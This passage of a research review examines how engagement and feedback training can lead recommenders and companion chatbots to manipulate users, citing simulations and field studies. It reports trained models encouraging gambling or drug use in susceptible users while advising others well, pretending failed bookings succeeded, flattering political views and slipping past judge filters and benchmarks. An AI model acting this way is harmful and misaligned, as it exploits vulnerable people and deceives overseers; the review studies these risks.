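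*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) showed in simulation that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action, could learn to recommend media in a way that shifted users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) also used simulated users, and compared a recommender trained for immediate engagement with one trained for engagement over a longer run of choices. The long-horizon system earned more engagement, 7.49 points against 5.71. It also pushed users strongly towards preferences that made their choices less random, and so easier to cater for. The other system pushed them in the same direction, but less. Judged by users' initial preferences, the long-horizon system's recommendations were worth −0.08, compared with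 1.99 for the system trained for immediate engagement.

The long-horizon recommender had access only to the lists it had offered and the items people chose, not to their preferences. A companion company's logs contain roughly the same kind of data. The team then retrained the recommender to score well by engagement, by users' starting preferences, and by the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the value of the recommendations, judged by users' starting preferences, rose to 6.21. These results show that the mechanism works in a setting the team chose so that the system would act on its incentive. In 2022 the team noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

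*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 field experiment that randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. These users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

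That asymmetry may explain why earlier experiments, which turned off the algorithm on Meta's platforms, found no change in political attitudes. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, those studies could not show whether early exposure had already shaped people's views. Taking Milo away from Ruth for a month might likewise reveal little about what he had changed in her. Researchers could learn more by giving him to people who had never had a companion.

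*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports another experiment, in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, the recommender learned from the new behaviour, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. However, the platform's staff caused the initial change rather than the recommender, and the campaign may have uncovered interests that people already had.

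Both experiments found lasting effects on real people, which makes the simulations harder to dismiss. But neither shows an algorithm changing people because it was rewarded for doing so. X's feed may have shifted opinions as a by-product of showing posts that attracted attention. Changing people's political views is also different from making them want the product itself.

### Objectives meant to avoid the problem

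If real-time reward is the problem, a different objective might avoid it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives that differ mainly in which version of the user does the judging.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user as she is at that step | Favours turning her into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The user as she is at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
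| Initial reward | The user as she was at the start | Can lock in her first preferences, and can still change her |
| Natural-shift reward | The user as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that, and can still change her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at that step, but the system must not alter how she changes | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user at that step, with later steps ignored | Still chooses clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
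| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system can still lead her away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of her that could come about | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward resembles ordinary training on human feedback, in which people judge a reply after reading it. Of the eight objectives, it gives the system the most freedom to change the user. In Bob's case, it favours converting him even when the system plans only one step ahead, because only his opinion after the conversion counts.

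Initial reward can favour changing the user, even though it judges the system only by the user's original wishes. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, and his AI assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it. Judged by his original ambition, the best policy is still to push him into poetry and keep him there, although he is miserable and no longer wants to be a poet. Natural-shift reward favours the same policy, because without the assistant Derek would have kept his ambition.

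The strictest objective permits a policy only if every version of the user considers it at least as good as inaction. It then rules out any policy that another permitted one could improve on for one version without making it worse for the rest. This works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. But the objective rules out both converting Bob and a personal trainer that nudges Diana off the sofa, because tired Diana objects, though energised Diana would be grateful. Bob's and Diana's cases have identical numbers, so a formula that uses only those numbers has to treat them alike, and deciding which changes are legitimate takes a moral judgement from outside the model.

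Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that a rule that doing nothing always satisfies will often recommend doing nothing. In their view, a system that people use regularly can't avoid influencing them, and designers should limit how it does so. They separate a person's preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and would have the system improve the person's wellbeing subject to constraints. One constraint limits how far the system may set these layers against each other, for example by feeding Ruth's want for one more message at the expense of her commitment to her sister. Another limits how much she may regret the whole course of events at the end. On its own, the regret constraint has the same weakness as final reward, because Ruth might regret nothing if she had changed enough. The framework is a sketch, and leaves open who sets the limits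 and how to measure the layers from a chat log.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes tracking people over long periods, including for signs that they are losing skills, and using the results as constraints or rewards in training. This could work better than rewarding long-term use, depending on what the company tracks. If it asks Ruth in six months whether she is happy with Milo, the reward again depends on opinions that Milo helped to shape. Her sleep and her ability to settle a disagreement at work without him would be harder to improve just by changing her opinion of him.

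### From an incentive to behaviour

The argument so far concerns what an objective favours, but a real system may never find or follow the policy that scores best. Krueger and colleagues note that a learner may not pursue even a revealed incentive, whether because it lacks capacity or data, by chance, or because another incentive is stronger. In their news simulation, the outer loop increased the drift in readers' interests only among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly.

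The objection is especially strong for companions. Return visits are already hard to trace to particular replies, and if changing the user takes days to increase use, the training signal has to link one evening's conversation to the minutes Ruth spends the following week. Ordinary improvements may also raise engagement more than influence would. If better jokes and a more reliable memory would immediately raise her use from 20 minutes a day to 60, the system would never gain by changing her wants to get 50. The theorem accounts for this, since it compares the changed user with the best the system could do for the unchanged one. An incentive to influence users is therefore most likely when a product can do little more to satisfy their existing wants. How close today's companions are to that point is unknown.

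Engagement can also rise without anyone changing. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may keep readers with extreme views and lose the moderates. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this shift in audience from a change in any one reader's interests. The same effect can raise time spent per visiting user, one of the measures Chai's researchers have used. If people who chat for five minutes a day leave and people who chat for two hours stay, the average rises even if nobody chats for longer.

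A system needs neither foresight nor a theory of the user to follow an incentive to influence people. The recommender in the 2022 simulation learned only from lists and choices, and the cooperating agents trained only on immediate reward. A system does need behaviour varied enough that some of it changes people in profitable ways, and a process that keeps the profitable behaviour. Companies provide such a process when they retrain on usage records or select versions by retention. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it is still an open empirical question whether deployed recommenders trained by reinforcement learning discover harmful long-term influence.

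## How a model learns to predict and elicit what a user responds to

A reward for engagement favours replies that keep people using an app, and there are two ways to find those replies. The model can predict, from what Ruth has written, which of Milo's possible replies she will respond to. Training can also involve trying many replies on many users and making the successful ones more likely. In practice the two work together, with trial and error finding replies that work on a certain kind of person and the model predicting whether Ruth is that kind of person.

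### What a conversation reveals

Psychologists often describe personality by the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which they usually measure with questionnaires. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could estimate these traits by talking to people. Each of 33 participants had twenty short chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, based on questions such as whether they would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A second model scored the traits from the transcripts, and the participants then filled in a standard 50-item questionnaire.

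The correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Squaring these figures shows that the two measures shared about 14% to 34% of their variation, which is useful but limited information about a person. The sample was also small, and most participants were young and well educated.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) reports weaker results. The highest correlation for any model was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait. One possible reason for the difference is that Matšenas's team wrote each question to bring out a particular trait and let the chatbot ask follow-up questions when an answer was vague.

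Longer contact may also help a model predict a user's responses. Park and colleagues, cited by Matšenas and colleagues, interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. A regular user of a companion app may well write more in a month than she would say in a two-hour interview, though she would be answering less systematic questions.

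Training for engagement requires a forecast of how people will react to a reply, not personality scores. These forecasts can be very accurate for large groups. When Han and colleagues at Meta used their reward model to score ten versions of the company's assistant, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates at which real users sent hearts. Meta can't tell from these averages whether a particular user will like a particular message.

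Such a forecast could pick up some uncomfortable patterns. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, it was more than 50% longer. The analysis controlled for how far into the conversation each message came, but people who are already attached to a chatbot probably both say romantic things and keep chatting. A reward model that predicts further messages would tend to score romantic replies highly whether or not they cause people to keep chatting.

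Language models can also recognise signs that a user is vulnerable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used a Claude model to grade each relevant conversation for signs of vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or isolation, on a four-level scale from none to severe. About one conversation in 300 showed severe signs. In validation tests across all the study's measures, more than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, though this is a fairly forgiving test with only four levels. The researchers wanted to study harm, but a system that profited from treating vulnerable people differently would need much the same ability.

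### What memory adds

A language model has no record of Ruth's earlier sessions unless the app supplies one. Typically the app stores notes or old messages and adds the relevant ones to the model's input before it replies. If Ruth mentions in March that she sleeps badly after arguments with her sister, the app can include that note in the input in June. The company can therefore adapt Milo to her without training a separate model.

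Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built a companion called Day that kept profiles of its users and followed conversational goals they didn't initially know about. Over a month, 22 adults spent about 75 hours chatting with it. Some felt pushed when Day kept asking for more detail about their feelings, and felt that it was taking over when it abruptly changed the subject. When the researchers later showed participants the profiles and strategies, some felt more in control, while others were disenchanted. The study explored who seemed to be steering the conversation, so it offers little evidence on whether the profiles made Day more influential.

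Evidence is mixed on whether personalisation makes AI systems more persuasive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some studies found that it made them about three percentage points more persuasive, while others found a small effect or none. In at least one trial, memory had little effect on human participants. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general increase.

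These averages could miss an important use of memory. A chatbot that knows Ruth's history may be only slightly better at making a given message persuasive, but it may still be able to tell which of several very different messages she would welcome. If only a few users respond well to a harmful reply, a system that can identify them gains a little reward overall, and the average effect on users stays close to zero.

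### Rewarding a model for learning about its user

A chatbot can also get information by asking for it. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a model to do so over several turns. In one of their two tasks, the model teaches a simulated student who learns best either through stories or through hands-on activities. After each exchange, a separate classifier estimates the probability, p, that the student belongs to the type that he or she really is. The teacher's curiosity reward for turn t is the increase in that probability:

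p_{t+1} − p_t

Suppose p starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.8 after the first exchange and 0.9 after the second. The teacher earns 0.3 and then 0.1, or 0.4 in total. Ten further exchanges that leave p at 0.9 earn nothing. The total depends only on where p starts and ends, so this reward gives the teacher no reason to drag out the lesson.

The training taught the teacher to ask about the student's preferences in its first message. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as judge, rated its conversations more personalised than those of a conventionally trained teacher in 75% of comparisons, but better overall in only 40%. A variant that rewarded increases in the logarithm of p won 57.5% of comparisons on overall quality and was about as good at personalisation.

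Two other versions of the reward went wrong in ways that matter for companions. One rewarded the teacher at every turn for how far p was above chance, which favoured longer conversations, though Wan's team hadn't intended that. With p at 0.9, each extra exchange added 0.4 points, so ten more added 4, even if the teacher learned nothing from them. Conversations grew longer during training and their quality fell.

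The other version rewarded the classifier for being certain, whether or not it was right. The resulting teacher did best of all with hands-on students and worst of all with those who preferred stories. In one example, a student had expressed a preference for stories, but the teacher insisted on hands-on work. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and suggest that the teacher had learned to make students look like one type to the classifier, encouraged by a main reward that ignored students' preferences. On a small scale and in conversation, this resembles Stuart Russell's worry about recommenders that make people more predictable.

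Wan's team had assigned every simulated student a fixed type, so they could prevent the problem by checking each guess against that type. A companion company has no such record of what Ruth really wants. It would probably have to check its guesses against her later behaviour, which Milo can influence. The prediction that Ruth will want to talk at bedtime becomes more accurate if Milo suggests a bedtime chat every night until she is used to it.

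Even a single question can influence what a user wants as well as reveal it. Suppose a chatbot called Milo asks a user, Ruth, whether it would help to have someone to talk to before she falls asleep. Her answer reveals something about what she wants, but the question has also made her imagine a comfort she may not have been considering. Psychologists have found that asking people whether they intend to do something can make them slightly more likely to do it. If Ruth says yes and starts opening the app at night, training would reinforce asking the question, whether it had uncovered a want or helped to produce one.

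### Learning by trial in four simulated settings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed experiment on how a chatbot might learn harmful ways to please its users, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters that had already been through safety training, and trained it further with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual replies labelled good or bad. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it doesn't require anyone to compare two replies to the same message.

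A second language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the team treated the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups, then used the updated version to produce the next round of conversations. The only exploration came from randomness in the chatbot's choice of words. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written about 128,000 opening situations across four settings, enough that none was used twice.

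| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or drink, and likes replies that support it | Encourage the harmful behaviour, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Wants to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Pretend that the booking worked, cast doubt on the plan, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
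| Action advice | Is undecided about a harmful act, and tends to give higher ratings after doing it | Leave out the risks, which makes the user much more likely to go ahead |
| Political questions | Asks about a politicised topic in a way that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the model behaved well in almost every setting, although it gave some bad advice about what to do and already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards and lottery tickets wanted reassurance about selling medication from work to pay for them. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed.

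Random variation was enough, which is surprising because the best-rated replies were often ones that safety training had discouraged. The researchers suggest that KTO is good at exploiting subtle differences. A reply that is slightly more indulgent than usual earns a slightly better rating, so the next round starts from a slightly more indulgent model. Whether such steps can lead to replies the base model would never write is a separate question.

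### Singling out susceptible users

In the experiments described so far, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams's team considered this unrealistic for therapy talk, since many people would prefer difficult advice to encouragement of a habit they want to break. They therefore divided the users into a susceptible group, who rated harmful encouragement highly, and a group who preferred sound advice. The chatbot could read notes about each user, like those a memory feature might store. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

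Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could not have received ratings as high by treating all users the same way, because susceptible users rated good advice lower and other users rated encouragement lower.

A simple calculation shows why the notes matter. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much reward from a susceptible user as it loses from anyone else. Giving that reply then raises the expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If 2% of users are susceptible, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the model needs a clue more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the others. A note that calls someone gullible could easily be that informative, but a single ambiguous message probably couldn't.

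In follow-up tests with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, Williams and colleagues made the clues less obvious. In one test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to exploit this difference even faster than it had learned to exploit the notes about gullibility. The team suggests that describing someone as gullible may initially make the model more careful. In another test, there were no notes and the users' messages contained few clues about which group they belonged to. The model had difficulty telling the groups apart after one turn but did so easily after two.

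The researchers then made the opening messages identical, so that the model could identify susceptible users only from how the conversation developed. Harmful behaviour occurred in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. Mistaking other users for susceptible ones would matter more if susceptible users were rare, but the team didn't repeat this version with susceptible users as a 2% minority.

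The favourite-colour test suggests that restricting what an app stores would not fully solve the problem. Even if a company banned notes about mental health, the model could still pick out susceptible users from any detail that correlates with susceptibility. In Ruth's case, that might be the time of day she writes or the length of her messages.

### How the model justified its replies

Williams's team also instructed a model trained with 10% susceptible users to write out its reasoning before each reply, which it had not done during training. One simulated user, a restaurant owner called Pedro, had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of losing his job because of exhaustion. When the notes about Pedro described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that he needed the drug for his work and advised him to take some. When the notes described him as open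 to other ways of managing stress, the same model urged him to stay off it. Asked in general terms whether recommending drug use is ever excusable, the model answered that it never is.

The written reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the facts of the case. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), by analogy with people who construct arguments for what they already want to do.

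In Pedro's case, the model's reasoning also included validating his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". That line doesn't establish that the model planned to retain him, because the reward depended on ratings and didn't count return visits. The model was also instructed repeatedly to find deeper motives for its answers, so it may have supplied a plausible one. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning need not reflect how it arrives at a reply. The difference in how the model treated the two versions of Pedro is firmer evidence than its written reasoning, because it shows in the replies themselves.

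### Why the defences fell short

Williams's team tried adding safety examples from two public datasets to the training data. This reduced harmful behaviour in therapy conversations only slightly, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, so a company that did the same would have a model that looked safer but still encouraged people to gamble.

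The team had more success with filtering. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, reviewed the conversations and removed harmful ones before they could be used as good examples. The team tried several versions, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in all four settings.

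Filtering fell short for two reasons. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the blatant cases, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. In booking assistance and action advice, the judge missed much of the subtler behaviour. Filtering stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant then learned to put people off booking at all, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This happened even though the judge was shown that the tool had failed and was instructed to treat hidden errors as deception. Once a filter removes the harmful behaviour it recognises, training reinforces whatever well-rated behaviour is left, and some of that may be harmful in ways that are harder to spot.

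Han and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in real data at Meta. Their reward model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Removing unsafe examples from the model's training data made only a marginal difference. The team relied instead on a separate safety reward to counter the problem, but safety scores still fell when they added the reward for hearts.

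Targeted behaviour is also hard to detect after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model in Williams's experiment scored the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests contain few prompts like the ones susceptible users would write, so they seldom trigger the behaviour. A more useful check would be to send the model the same message many times with different user profiles attached and compare the replies. A company could do this with real profiles, but an outside tester would have to guess which details matter.

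### Exploiting a weakness and creating a want

The pharmacist already wanted to gamble before the chatbot encouraged her. The political users already had their opinions, and the people booking flights wanted only to hear that their booking had gone through. In these settings, the model found replies that exploited existing wants or gaps in what the user could see. Williams's team calls this behaviour "feedback gaming" and prefers to keep "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's preferences or values.

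Action advice comes closest to eliciting a desire, because the user starts out undecided and the chatbot persuades them to act. For example, someone wondering whether to try online bingo goes ahead and tries it. But the researchers describe this setting as unrealistic. They programmed the simulated users to have a good experience after the harmful act, which could raise their ratings of the chatbot. They also argue that some real people would react this way at first, and that a model able to target small groups needs only a few of them.

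Other features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to companions. The reward came from ratings, while a companion company may care more about time spent or return visits. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. The team tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but this was too unstable to produce much more harm than the short version. No simulated user came back later with a stronger want than before, so the experiment couldn't test for an influence incentive.

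Exploiting a want could still strengthen it. Someone who hears every night that her next lottery ticket is a sensible investment may want tickets more by the end of the month. To test this, researchers would need users whose wants can change between sessions, and a comparison group whose chatbot didn't encourage those wants. The 2022 recommender simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues included such users, but its system chose items from a list and did not hold conversations.

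### Larger models and real users

Williams's team found similar harmful behaviour after training three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, so the results were not peculiar to one small model. All these models date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's. Newer models should be better at reading people, but they have also had more safety training, so it is hard to predict which difference would matter more.

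In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) also found that training models to predict what each member of their audience thought made their messages slightly more successful on average. Two models with about eight billion parameters wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and twenty simulated people chose between competing versions. One training method had the model imitate the winning versions, and the other added the prediction task.

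El and Zou found that harmful content increased after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm they measured, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The exception was the other model's posts, where disinformation fell. Real people also compared product descriptions written before and after training. They chose the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so techniques learned from simulated customers carried over to some extent. However, the models were writing one-off messages to strangers, with no relationship to build on.

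Conversations with Claude provide evidence on whether real users reward replies that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, looking for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over important decisions. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Users who had acted on Claude's advice against their own values gave below-average ratings, often because they already regretted it.

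This makes the central assumption of the 2024 simulations more credible, since some people give good ratings to conversations that may harm them. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The data also suggest that users can give low ratings to harmful conversations once they notice the harm, so ratings are a particularly poor safeguard against harm that users don't notice, or notice only after closing the app.

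Meta's test with hearts is one of the closest real-world counterparts, as it used real users' reactions to train a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters. Han and colleagues found fairly mild changes. The GPT-4o update produced more worrying behaviour in a deployed assistant, but OpenAI had changed several things at once. Neither company reported whether its model treated susceptible users differently, and a change in average tone wouldn't reveal such a difference.

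Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai. They suggest that such training could have been responsible, but the chatbots may instead have simply been continuing a dark conversation the way much human writing would. To tell these explanations apart, the companies would need to send the same messages to versions of the model from before and after engagement training and compare the replies.

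## Whether training data limit what a model can discover

A model trained on human text might only be able to captivate people in ways that humans have already written about. Schiller and colleagues think training data might impose this limit but need not. They cite *Captivation Lures and Social Robots* (Hansen and Søgaard, 2024), from a conference on the philosophy of social robots, for the idea that a model could explore. Hansen and Søgaard say companion AI can keep generating and refining ways to captivate users, including ways nobody has seen before. They note that public relations has also long tried to shape desires, but it needed people to analyse the audience and write the material.

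Nearly everything Milo writes to Ruth is new as a string of words, so the training data can't be limiting the wording. If each word of a fifty-word reply had a one-in-five chance of coming next, the whole reply would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁵. The data might instead limit which tactics Milo uses, such as making her feel guilty for leaving, or the order in which Milo uses several tactics over an evening or a month. A tactic can be very rare in the base model's output without being absent, so any limit depends largely on what training does with rare replies.

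### What a drift penalty allows

The clearest mechanism that could keep a companion close to its training data is the penalty for drifting away from the base model. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the base model gives reply y, π(y) for the probability after training, and r(y) for the reward. Training maximises the average, over the new model's replies, of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where β sets the price of drifting. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

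π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward multiplies each reply's old probability.

Suppose one in every thousand replies from Milo's base model is a complaint that he was lonely without Ruth, and the reward model scores these complaints one point above everything else. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a complaint by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and complaints rise from 0.1% of replies to about 96%. With β at 0.5, the odds are multiplied by only about 7.4, and complaints rise to about 0.7%. A one-point lead is not enormous, since it means people would pick the complaint over another reply about 73% of the time.

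| Share of replies under the base model | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.7% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 2% | 99.8% |
| One in a billion | 0.0000007% | 0.002% | 33% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are the strongest case for a limit, since multiplying a probability of zero by any number still gives zero. But true zeros are unusual. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every possible next word a nonzero probability, so every reply of finite length has one too. A reply becomes impossible only if the software discards unlikely words before choosing, as many systems do.

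Rarity alone does little to keep a highly rewarded reply from becoming common. A one-in-a-thousand reply needs a reward lead of about 6.9β to become as common as all other replies combined. A one-in-a-billion reply needs about 20.7β, so being a million times rarer only triples the lead required.

The penalty also weakens if the company keeps resetting the reference model. Suppose it trains Milo with β at 0.5, adopts the result as the new reference model and trains again. The multipliers compound, and over five rounds the share of complaints rises from 0.1% to 0.7%, 5%, 29%, 75% and 96%, the same level a single round with β at 0.1 would reach. No round looks drastic compared with the one before. Resetting the reference model this way is an established technique, which Wu and colleagues describe as part of ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning.

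Best-of-n selection does much less to make a rare reply common. Sampling n candidates multiplies the reply's chance of appearing by at most n, however high it scores. With the four candidates that Chai used, Ruth would see a one-in-a-thousand complaint at most 0.4% of the time, and with sixteen about 1.6%. Matching the 96% above would take around 3,100 candidates for every message. Selection also leaves the language model unchanged, so a successful complaint doesn't make later ones more likely.

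That protection disappears if the company fine-tunes the model on the winning replies, because the next round of selection then starts from a model that already produces them more often. If each message gets four candidate replies and the model learns to imitate the winners perfectly, the complaint's share of replies would grow from 0.1% to about 98% in six rounds. Nie and colleagues use a similar procedure at Meta, and rebuild the fine-tuning dataset from recent user messages for every new version of the model.

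### Scale, sequences and new data

The formula describes where ideal training would end, but real training can reinforce only the replies the model produces along the way. According to *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), the amount of training needed stays manageable if the base model already gives a good reply a reasonable probability. If the base model does little better than picking words at random, making that reply likely may take exponentially many steps.

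A popular app can partly overcome this difficulty through volume. At 100 million messages a day, a kind of reply that has a one-in-a-billion chance should appear about once every ten days. The model learns very little from one appearance, though, since Ruth may have kept typing for an unrelated reason. Either the reward model has to predict the reply's appeal from similar ones, or training has to reach it gradually, through milder versions that are more common and already receive slightly higher reward. Experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which a safety-trained model still learned harmful replies, suggest that the gradual route can work.

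Novelty can also come from the order of ordinary replies. Suppose that at each turn Milo either asks a question, teases Ruth or mentions that he missed her. Over 30 turns, there are 3³⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, possible sequences. Human writing can contain only a tiny fraction of them, so a model could follow a sequence that no author has written, even if every sentence in it is ordinary.

Blind trial and error would not get far with this many possible sequences. An app that sends 100 million replies a day completes about 3.3 million conversations of this length, so it would need about 170,000 years to try each sequence once. To find a good sequence, training needs some sign of progress along the way or a method of searching ahead.

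*Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) applied such a method to dialogue. It paired a chatbot with a simulated user and explored possible continuations by Monte Carlo tree search, a technique used in Go programs. The reward came from the simulated user's reaction later in the conversation. Training on pairs of better and worse paths increased engagement in emotional support and in persuasion for good causes. However, the search depends on how realistic the simulated user is, and a path that engages the simulation may not engage Ruth.

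Developers built deliberate exploration into companion chatbots before today's language models existed. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) treats conversation as a Markov decision process in which the chatbot aims for long-term engagement, measured by the expected number of turns per session. In one example, the chatbot brings up a popular singer, later recommends a song, and learns from the response what the user likes. Microsoft's developers described their approach as trial and error that balanced exploration against using what already worked. XiaoIce chose among skills that people had built, such as chatting about music or booking tickets, so it had much less room to invent than a model that writes freely.

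The training data also change once people use the app. Meta's pipeline draws on millions of real conversations, prunes near-duplicates and ensures that opening exchanges make up at least 10% of the sample, because first impressions matter. Annotators rewrite poor replies, and experts design prompts that make a model produce alternatives. The next version therefore learns from text that did not exist during pre-training, including people's reactions to a machine that talks like a friend, which older writing hardly contains.

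### What reinforcement learning adds to the base model

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If training only makes correct answers more frequent, the trained model should beat the original on a single attempt but lose its lead as k grows.

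Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts on one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The team read the reasoning behind 25 of the hardest grade-school problems that a base model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

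Yue and colleagues did find that distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, can add new patterns of reasoning. This suggests that new text can extend a model's range more easily than a new reward can. A companion chatbot company can get new text from users' chats and annotators' rewrites.

Wu and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 attempts per question and compared which questions each model could solve. The second version of ProRL's model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. On a graph-colouring task, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, though the base and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. But on three other tasks, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead however many attempts the researchers allowed.

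Several papers from 2026 also find that training mostly amplifies what a model can already do. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on single attempts by 2.1 percentage points, but the trained model solved fewer problems than its base model when both had 64 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much longer training, however, brought modest gains in reasoning. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from how training progresses that current methods mainly strengthen patterns established in its earliest stages.

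Other results from the same year point to more than amplification. *KARL* (2026) trained a model for knowledge tasks that take several steps. After three rounds of training, the model did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen, though the base model might have caught up if given thousands of attempts, as Wu and colleagues allowed. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective, and its model solved three competition problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained version had solved. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) described the question as still under debate.

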